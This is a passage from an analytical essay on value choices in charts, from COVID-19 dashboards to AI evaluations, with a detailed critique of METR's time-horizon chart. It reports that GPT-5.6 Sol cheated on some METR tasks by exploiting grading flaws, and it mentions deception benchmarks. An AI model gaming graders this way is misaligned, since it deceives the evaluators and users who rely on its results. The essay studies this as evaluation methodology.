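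A wide interval may still reflect the real uncertainty, and an official's dislike of it does not show that a narrower one would lead to better decisions. Hadley and colleagues recorded people's stated preferences but did not test their understanding. Of the 27 interviewees, 15 were modellers, so much of the evidence is second-hand. One remark, that people who aren't modellers always see graphs as predictions, does fit the reaction to the British briefing of October 2020.

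### Competent charts from opponents of the rules

Better charts would not have ended the argument over masks. In *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 500,000 tweets about pandemic charts and followed five Facebook groups opposed to mask rules from March to September 2020. Members often used the same data as health officials, but questioned how officials had collected it and debated how each part of a chart changed its message. On Twitter, opponents of masks used charts, many of them polished enough for a scientific paper or the *Financial Times*, to argue that the crisis was over and the restrictions were excessive.

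Part of this disagreement was about values. Protesters reasoned that a disease that seriously affects a few people should not limit the freedom of the majority, and no choice of axis can settle that. Lee and colleagues go further and conclude that objective data analysis does not exist, but this doesn't follow from their evidence. Whether masks reduce transmission is a factual question, and they say that most of the evidence shows masks do. A well-made chart can still support a false conclusion if it leaves out important evidence.

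Something similar could easily happen with AI. The AI Security Institute has found that safeguards take longer to break, and that all of them can still be broken. Each finding would make an accurate chart, and people on opposite sides of the debate would choose different charts.

### Georgia's bars and Georgia's map

In May 2020, Georgia's health department published a bar chart of new cases in the five counties with the most infections. The bars fell steadily from left to right, but only because the dates were out of order. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Where does Sunday take place twice a week?* points out that the chart put 2 May before 26 April. In the correct order, the bars showed no clear downward trend.

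According to GCN (2020), the governor's spokeswoman said the chart was supposed to show values in descending order so that people could see the peaks more easily, while the health department blamed an error in sorting the dates. The chart was wrong under either explanation, because readers expect dates to run in order. Nobody who knew the dates were out of order would have preferred the chart that way, whatever they thought about reopening the state. The department corrected the chart, and the governor's office apologised.

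Georgia's health department coloured counties from blue to red on its map of infection rates, and it raised the rate a county needed to turn red. Harry Heiman, a public health professor, told the newspaper that a third to a half of the state would have been red under the earlier key. In July, WSB-TV reported on a tweet comparing two of the state's maps, published 15 days apart. The maps looked alike, although total cases had risen by 49%.

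The Georgia Department of Public Health's *Improvements Coming to COVID-19 Daily Status Report* (2020) then announced that the colour scale would change every four weeks to keep the differences between counties visible. This helps an official deciding where to send testing teams, because with fixed colours a bad enough epidemic would turn every county red. But a shop owner deciding whether to reopen needs to know whether infections are rising, and a changing scale hides this. The right colours depend on whose decision the map is for, as they did when the CDC recoloured its map in 2022. Georgia could have helped both readers by publishing a second map with fixed colours.

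Some of Georgia's charts also dated cases by when symptoms began. This is a sensible way to track infections, but reports took weeks to arrive, so the latest bars were always too short and the epidemic seemed to be fading. Modellers in Canada and the UK marked this kind of delay in grey, according to Hadley and colleagues.

### Bars, zones and grades for AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how people read charts of AI results, so the case for applying these findings to AI rests on evidence from the pandemic and older research on graphs. Even so, people can spot some faults in charts without an experiment.

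At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning, but its bar was taller than the one for the older o3 model, which scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%. On another chart, about deceptive behaviour, GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% but was shorter than o3's, labelled 47.4%. No set of values would justify these bars, or Georgia's shuffled dates. OpenAI's written announcement had correct charts and put GPT-5's deception figure at 16.5%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly admitted the mistake.

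There can be good reasons to shorten an axis. But suppose two models score 72% and 75%. The second bar is two and a half times as tall as the first if the axis starts at 70%, but only 4% taller if the axis starts at zero. Padilla and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate small differences when an axis is shortened.

Sometimes a small difference deserves emphasis, though. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests lets through half as many as one that stops 98%, but the two look almost identical when their success rates are plotted as bars starting at zero. An evaluator can plot the failure rates instead, as 1% and 2%, which shows the difference without cutting the axis. A customer might care more about the successes and a regulator about the failures.

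Leaving out error bars makes a result look more certain than it is. Two plain bars at 68.8% and 55.3% would suggest that AI clearly helped with the cell-culture task in Active Site's laboratory trial, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 29 percentage points, which includes zero.

People can misread error bars. Padilla and colleagues note that even published researchers misinterpret confidence intervals. A common mistake is to assume that two results don't differ if their error bars overlap. If each result has a margin of 10 points, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so a gap of 16 points is statistically significant even though the bars overlap. Evaluators can avoid this problem by plotting the difference itself.

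Traffic-light zones and letter grades hide how much models' results differ. Under Shanghai AI Lab's scheme, two models with nearly the same result can fall on opposite sides of the yellow line, and two models in the yellow zone may have very different results.

Converting scores to letter grades also involves a choice about how to round. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B− (2.7). Rounding down is defensible for an organisation that would rather understate safety than overstate it, but readers who see only the letter can't tell that the score was rounded down.

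### Better, but by how much?

A chart with a full axis, error bars and well-chosen colours can still mislead if equal distances on it do not stand for equal amounts of what readers care about. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that every chart of AI capability has this problem. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20 to 30°C, but the finishing order of a race does not show whether the winner was a second or a minute ahead. Lewis thinks AI measures are more like the finishing order, because they can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

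Benchmark scores don't have equal units, because the questions determine how hard it is to gain each point. Going from 40% to 50% may take a slight improvement, and going from 50% to 60% a huge one. Ratings based on head-to-head contests, like those in chess, do have equal units, but the units measure the odds of winning, so a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not 999 times as good at coding.

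Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where x is how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the test. A score of 27% corresponds to an x of about −1, 50% to 0, and 88% to about 2. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the step from 27% to 50%, but that ratio comes from the assumed curve. Lewis accepts that other reasonable curves would leave the broad trend much the same. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to separate the current models, so a steady rise in the index, or a sudden acceleration, may partly reflect the tests.

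METR measures time horizon in minutes, which have equal intervals and a true zero, but Lewis doubts that ability rises in proportion to time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that upgrade would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, which METR often uses, the upgrade is about 1.3 doublings and looks like one step among many. Both axes put the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the data which spacing matches their ability.

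The best answer to Lewis is that decisions about AI seldom require a measure of ability itself. The computer-based trial of novices measured AI's help in extra correct answers, and FAR.AI measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. Both units have equal intervals, and people can decide how much an extra answer or dollar matters to them. The error-cost rule uses a probability of harm rather than a capability score, and an evaluator checking a threshold needs to know only which side of it a model is on. Lewis himself regards economic measures as the least bad, and thinks people can often tell that one gap is larger than another even without a proper scale.

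This answer works less well for claims about the pace of progress. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI capabilities to improve at double the expected rate, and doubling a rate has a clear meaning only if every unit is the same size. The policy's example uses computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which have such units. Someone who measured progress by benchmark scores could reach a different verdict on the same models. A chart offered as evidence of such a doubling should therefore have an axis labelled with its unit, such as minutes of skilled human work, instead of "capability".

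## The METR time-horizon chart, choice by choice

METR first published the most widely cited chart of AI progress in March 2025. It plots each leading model's 50% time horizon against the model's release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this horizon as the time skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* compared the trend to Moore's law, and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

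Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. To get that number, METR had to choose tasks, time people on them, run the model, fit a curve and pick a success rate. It then had to choose an axis for the chart.

### Choosing the tasks

The version of the test that METR used for Opus 4.6 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal, and a program can grade the result. This makes the test easy to repeat but excludes work that depends on colleagues, knowledge of an old codebase or good judgment.

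Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and to time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 tasks fell in that range. One more success would have raised a model's success rate on them by 7 percentage points. The topics were also public, so a company could have trained its models on similar work without meaning to distort the chart. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and from May 2026 METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

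METR estimates the resulting uncertainty by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

A different kind of task can give a very different horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the original paper, wrote in January 2026 that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, 12 hours on software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of screen work. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval around the software figure, but it wouldn't show whether software is the right subject to measure. Software is a sensible choice for someone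 worried about AI automating AI research, but a poor one for planning call-centre staffing.

### Timing the people

METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa says ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer overall. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

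These times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four.

In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's human completion times are also too long. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and collected only about three successful times per task for the original paper. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, although it also gave bonuses for success and speed. Witkin's best evidence is METR's own finding that, on a few real issues from its code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the engineers it had recruited.

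METR agrees that its task times are probably longer than an expert would need on familiar work, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. That comparison is fair for a manager choosing between an AI model and a freelancer, but a manager choosing between the model and the people who wrote the code would need to divide the horizon by perhaps 5 or more. Witkin is right that "humans" is too broad a term for METR's sample, but no single comparison group would suit both managers.

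### Running the models

METR staff first tune the software that lets the model use tools, using a separate, smaller set of tasks. They then run the model about six times on each task in the main set, limiting its time and how much text it can produce. Afterwards, they look for runs in which the model passed by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading program.

How to count those runs can matter more than any statistical choice. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports three results:

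| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone asking what the model could do without cheating might prefer to leave out the cheating runs, but if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, this removes failures and overstates its ability. Counting cheating as success measures only how well the model gets past the grader, which is still useful to anyone who plans to rely on automatic checks.

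### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the model's passes and failures. It assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped logistic curve. If t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the slope, the probability of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the slope β. The larger β is, the more sharply the chance of success drops once tasks get longer than h. METR finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual results most probable.

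The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Rearranging the formula for t takes three steps:

1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β

(1 − p)/p = (t/h)^β

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. METR's data file puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 719 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, so 70/719 = (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.60. Entering other success rates gives the rest of the curve:

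| Success rate | Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute |

The last three rows are extrapolated from the assumed shape of the curve, not measured by counting how often Opus 4.6 passes five-minute tasks. Kwa says that fitting a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. METR has 228 tasks across all lengths. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

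The choice of a logistic curve is a matter of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially as tasks get longer. The models ranked in much the same order under both curves, and their time horizons were similar.

### How far other choices move the estimate

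In March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis, repeating its calculation with other reasonable choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. Unlike the mistake, the choices in the next table are all defensible:

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
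|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | About 70 min |
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower | Up to twice as long |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min | About 51 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 76 min |
| Private tasks and the correction together | 5 h 20 min | 61 min |

Other changes mattered less. Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, and dropping the shortest tasks changed the results by less than 10%.

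All the larger changes lower the 50% horizon, so 12 hours is near the top of what a reasonable analyst might report. The correction for errors in human times is the least certain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of zero or one as large as 60%. With private tasks and the correction together, different curve shapes gave horizons between 5 h 9 min and 5 h 36 min, at the bottom of METR's published interval.

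With a logistic curve, doing better on easy tasks can also lower a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed all of them, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it stayed above 80% up to a longer task length but fell below 50% at a shorter one. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

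Opus 4.6's result may be lower on the private tasks because Anthropic trained it on the public ones. Witkin had warned of this risk, estimating that about a third of the main group of tasks in the original chart had public solutions. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that mattered most. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The drop came almost entirely from a few public research tasks about optimising programs, which Opus 4.6 seems to be very good at. Most other models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%.

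Analysts can settle some of these choices by checking which method better predicts results that were not used to fit it. METR held out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest. The most accurate method gave every model the same slope. With this method, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the same method and let the curve bend. In their analysis of 26 models, this improved the average predictions on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

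Someone has to decide whose prediction errors count most, and prediction can't settle that choice. METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones (16 × 1/4). Counting every task equally would favour the kind of task METR could most easily produce in bulk, while counting every family equally would give a single odd task as much influence as a family of 16. METR's weighting is a compromise between the two, and it makes little difference here, since dropping it changed the horizons by less than 10%.

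### Choosing a success rate

Data can't settle which success rate to read from the curve, although better data could settle the curve's shape. The 50% rate suits someone tracking a trend because the slope drops out of the formula at 50%, so the estimate depends less on the part of the curve that is hardest to measure.

Someone who wants a model to work unattended needs a much higher success rate. If a success saves a company V and an unnoticed failure costs it L, then, as in the error-cost rule, using the model is worthwhile only when its success rate p is greater than L/(L + V). If an unnoticed failure costs 49 times what a success saves, the company needs a success rate of 98%. Kwa also says that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, that rate corresponds to tasks of about a minute. A programmer who can quickly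 test whether the model's code works has much less to lose from a failure and might accept 50%.

For some kinds of misuse, an occasional success is enough. A hacker who spends $100 on each attempt and expects to gain $100,000 from a success profits on average at any success rate above 0.1%. On 30-hour tasks, about the longest METR tested, the curve still puts Opus 4.6's chance of success at 37%. An evaluator who reported only the 98% horizon of one minute would badly understate what such a hacker could do with the model.

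As in Anthropic's test of hidden instructions, repeated attempts at one task help less than independent attempts would, because models tend to pass or fail the same task every time. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have done so in about 60%. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a hacker gains more by trying the model on many different targets than by repeating one attack.

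The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% horizon of about 6.4 hours, roughly half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon is about 90 minutes, compared with 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The two curves cross at a success rate of about 73%, so Gemini has the longer horizon only for someone who needs a higher rate than that. The order at 80% is uncertain, because the intervals run from 27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6 and from 52 to 159 minutes for Gemini. Kwa also warns that the two horizons are not independent. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has only one slope and becomes flatter everywhere.

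*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues against using any fixed success rate because it probably understates how fast models are approaching human level. For example, if skilled people finish only 60% of very long tasks, a model that also finishes 60% matches them but still has no 80% horizon at that length. This is a good argument for measuring models against people when the question is whether AI can replace them. It is less relevant to an operator who needs 98% reliability whether a person or a model does the work.

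### Drawing the axis and the line

METR often draws the chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. On a linear axis, almost every model before 2025 would sit at the bottom, and the chart would seem to shoot up suddenly. The logarithmic axis is better for checking whether growth has been steady, but Romano and colleagues found that many readers misjudge amounts on such an axis.

The logarithmic axis also makes the uncertainty look smaller. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends 6.7 hours below the estimate and 48.6 hours above it. The upper part of the error bar would be about seven times as long as the lower part on a linear axis, but it is only twice as long on a logarithmic one. A reader could easily miss that the data are compatible with a horizon of more than a working week.

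Equal distances on this axis may not mark equal advances either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI models and found that it hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Models could therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. So some models from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o period were closer in ability than their horizons suggest.

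The reported speed of progress depends on which models the analyst fits the trend to. METR's original paper used models released since 2019 and found that horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's later fit to models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported about 3.6 months. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by roughly 3, 7 and 10. Analysts should use the recent trend if they think the methods behind recent models have changed the pace for good, and give more weight to the longer one if they suspect a temporary burst.

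### From test tasks to real work

Critics have objected most to what people infer from the chart. Witkin points out that METR had scored its original tasks for messiness (features of real work such as changing conditions and mistakes that are hard to undo). On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much of an engineer's job AI can do today, but it would have been a worse choice for tracking a trend, because low scores leave less room to distinguish between models.

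According to a reader's comment on Witkin's article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was among those who doubted, when the chart came out, that the trend would extend beyond software. METR later found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differed greatly. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin objects that those tests share METR's faults, since many use guessed human times, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. METR's follow-up is therefore evidence against software being a special case among benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence about work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

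OpenAI and Google have since published figures on how their models perform in their employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with time horizons estimated from METR's chart and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models of September 2026, Naam's estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

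The estimate of 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement. In its November 2026 update, METR found that the best public models reached about 27 hours at a 50% success rate, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. For the models METR measured earlier in the year, 80% horizons were roughly a tenth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. At the same ratio, the best public models would have an 80% horizon of about 3 to 7 hours. That is still about 14 to 34 times OpenAI's figure, so most readers can expect much less from a model at work than METR's chart suggests.

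Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the requests in a workplace are impossible because they are unclear or the necessary files are missing. The highest possible success rate is then 85%, so to succeed at 80% of all requests, a model with the same curve as Opus 4.6 would have to succeed at about 94% (0.80/0.85) of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon would fall from 70 minutes to about 7, though its ability had not changed. The lower number is the better figure for a company deciding how much work to hand over, because it will face impossible requests too, but 70 minutes is the better figure for estimating what the model could do under good conditions.

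METR's update also added tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but such tasks are difficult to place on a chart measured in hours. Human staff have to decide which evaluations are useful and which arguments are good, so the value judgments move from the choice of success rate to the grading.

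### What survives every reasonable choice

METR has conceded much of what its critics say about individual models. Kwa wrote in January that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Kwa stands by the long-run rate of growth, which would not change if the human times for all tasks were wrong by the same factor. If every human time were ten times too long, correcting them would shrink every horizon tenfold and move the line on the logarithmic axis down without changing its slope. Models would then reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or about two years at the original pace of seven months per doubling and one year at 3.6 months.

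Witkin replies that the errors may not be the same across all tasks. An expert can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but might do a ten-hour task in two hours. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but the exaggeration grows steadily to a factor of 5 at ten hours. A measured horizon of ten hours would then be only two hours, and models would have gone from 1 minute to 120 instead of from 1 to 600. That is 6.9 doublings instead of 9.2, so the doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 3.6. If the exaggeration reached a factor of 18, the highest figure from METR's own code, the doubling time would be about 6.6 months, nearly twice the original estimate, but growth would still be rapid and exponential.

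*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, comes to a similar conclusion. ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in human times that METR's intervals leave out. This widened the intervals around models' horizons by only 14%, although Witkin had expected the uncertainty to be enormous. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data.

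Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of how models' ability on METR's tasks has grown, even for readers who doubt that a 12-hour time horizon corresponds to 12 hours of human work.

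This agreement covers only the past. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. They fit about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures Project, which uses time horizons to forecast when AI will be able to automate programming. Its forecast depends on how much faster each doubling comes than the one before, which the existing data barely constrain. Changing that one assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

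## Ways to make the choices visible, and whether they work

METR publishes its data, so outsiders can recalculate its time horizons, and it has shown how much its own choices change the result. Most evaluation reports give readers much less information. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and colleagues published the manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in *Nature* in June 2020, when governments were relying heavily on epidemic models with the same fault.

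In a manifesto of only a few pages, Saltelli and colleagues asked modellers to vary their uncertain inputs together, avoid adding detail that the data can't support, and suit each model to its purpose. They also asked modellers to give the people a model affects a say in it, avoid figures more precise than the evidence supports, and admit what they don't know. The manifesto sets out principles, so an evaluator who agrees with all of it still has to work out what to report.

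### A register of choices

One option is a register of choices, a table in which evaluators list what they chose, what else they could reasonably have chosen, who decided, and who bears the harm if the choice is wrong. Take an invented company that tests a new model and reports, "The model does not reach the danger threshold." The company recruited 120 novices for an eight-week trial and gave 60 of them the model and 60 only the internet. Nine people in the AI group and six in the internet group finished all three laboratory tasks. The threshold is a doubling of novices' success, and the measured increase was a factor of 1.5. The register might have these entries:

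| Choice | What the company chose | Reasonable alternatives | Who decided | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Novices, with the model's safeguards on | Science graduates, or safeguards off | Safety team | The public, if skilled attackers or thieves get more help |
| Success | All three tasks | Two of the three | Outside laboratory | The public, if partial success is enough for an attacker |
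| People counted | Everyone who enrolled | Regular attenders only | Statistician | The public, if dropouts hide the help that persistent users get |
| Threshold | Twice the internet group's success rate | 1.5, 3 or 5 times | Company executives | The public if it is too high, customers if it is too low |
| Standard of evidence | Act if the probability of reaching the threshold is above a third | Act above 10%, or above 50% | Chief executive | The public if it is too high, customers if it is too low |

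Staff can fill in such a table quickly if they record decisions as they make them. But a real trial involves hundreds of small decisions, so staff have to select the ones that could change the verdict. A company could use that selection to leave out the awkward ones.

Harvard and Winsberg argue in *‘Managing values’ in health economics modelling* that modellers can seldom say which values and beliefs led to a decision, because each decision depends on so many others. Their example is a model of asthma in Canada that will estimate whether air filters are worth their cost. The modellers have to assume how severe wildfires will be over the next 16 years. If they use a wide range, they may be reporting the uncertainty honestly, or they may want filters to look like poor value in many cases.

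A register can't show why the modellers chose a particular range. But a reader who sees the range and the alternatives can still ask for the result with worse fires. The column for who decided also helps, since readers have more reason to be suspicious if a filter manufacturer picked the range.

### Several thresholds and several analyses

Reporting one result against several thresholds takes no new data. In the invented trial, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/9 − 1/60 + 1/6 − 1/60), or about 0.49. A doubling lies ln 2 − ln 1.5 ≈ 0.29 above the estimate, which is 0.58 standard errors. On a bell curve, that leaves a 28% probability that the true ratio is 2 or more. The error-cost rule calls for action when p is greater than F/(F + M), which is the same as

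M/F > (1 − p)/p

so each probability implies how much worse than a false alarm a miss must be before the threshold counts as reached.

| Danger threshold | Probability that the model reaches it | Act if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the internet group's success | 50% | 1 |
| 2 times | 28% | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 8% | 11 |
| 5 times | 0.7% | About 130 |

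The company's sentence is therefore right only for someone who thinks a miss is less than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows this, but it also removes the single verdict that busy readers want.

Analysts can repeat a calculation with every reasonable combination of choices, which statisticians call a specification-curve or multiverse analysis. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A reader of only one team's paper would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of analysis.

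Two of the choices in the company's register give four analyses:

| People counted | Tasks needed | AI group | Internet group | Probability of at least a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Three | 9 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 28% |
| Regular attenders | Three | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 42% |
| Everyone | At least two | 21 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 10% |
| Regular attenders | At least two | 20 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 19% |

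The chief executive's standard was a probability of one third, so the verdict changes if the statistician counts only regular attenders and requires all three tasks.

Ten such choices with two options each would give 2^10 = 1,024 analyses, and somebody has to decide which are reasonable. A company could hide an unwelcome result among hundreds of weak analyses that support the opposite conclusion. The method also can't show what science graduates could do, or what novices could do with the safeguards off, because this trial didn't test those scenarios and doing so would require new experiments.

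### Adjustable weights and panels

The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, lets visitors rate the importance of 11 topics, such as housing, health and safety, and then ranks countries using those ratings as weights. Jérôme Kasparian and Antoine Rolland found in 2012 that 16 countries could come first under some set of weights, but only Canada, Australia and Sweden did so over a substantial share of all possible weights. Most comparisons between two countries hardly depended on the weights.

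With the same controls, an AI scorecard would show readers which parts of its ranking depend on values, such as Meta's place in the AI Safety Index, and which hardly do, such as Anthropic's. But readers can only reweight the indicators the designers included, and many will probably keep the default settings. A company could also advertise whichever weights favour it. Adjustable weights don't suit a release decision, where somebody has to choose one answer for everybody.

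A panel drawn from the public could choose the default. Harvard and Winsberg discuss a proposal by the philosopher Andrew Schroeder to base the headline result on the public's values and show results based on other values as sensitivity analyses. In the asthma model, a survey could ask people how to represent future wildfires when nobody knows how bad they will be. In the invented trial, a panel could say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. If it said ten, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%, so the company's headline would change to "reached" under all four analyses.

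Panels are the most expensive of these methods. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who supports them, concedes that they are hard to carry out and may achieve little. Another philosopher, Soazig Le Bihan, objects that a polarised public has no single set of values to consult, and that marginalised groups would have reason to distrust the majority's values. Another concern, raised in health economics, is that only patients will volunteer.

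Modellers could instead ask which errors the users of their results most want to avoid. This works for a climate service advising a farmer, but it works badly when the user is a company deciding whether to sell its own product, because other people bear much of the harm from a missed risk.

### The sentence rewritten

With the register and the two analyses, the company could replace its sentence with this:

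> We gave 60 novices our model, with its safeguards on, and another 60 only the internet. After eight weeks, 15% of the first group and 10% of the second had finished three laboratory tasks. Our danger threshold is a doubling of the success rate. We estimate a 28% probability that the model reaches it, and three other reasonable analyses gave 10%, 19% and 42%. With a threshold of 1.5 times, the probability would be 50%, and with 3 times it would be 8%. Our chief executive judged a missed danger to be twice as bad as a false alarm, which means we would act only if the probability were above 33%, and approved the release. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad would treat the threshold as reached. We did not test science graduates, or the model without its safeguards.

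This takes less than a minute to read. The sentence about the chief executive would be uncomfortable to publish because few people would say an epidemic is only twice as bad as a delayed product. That discomfort is useful because it might lead the company to choose a stricter standard before anyone outside reads the report.

The company could write in its headline that the model probably falls short of the threshold but has roughly a one in four chance of reaching it. METR hedged its verdict on Anthropic's July 2026 models similarly, although readers have to guess what probability it meant by "plausible".

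### What the reporting rules leave out

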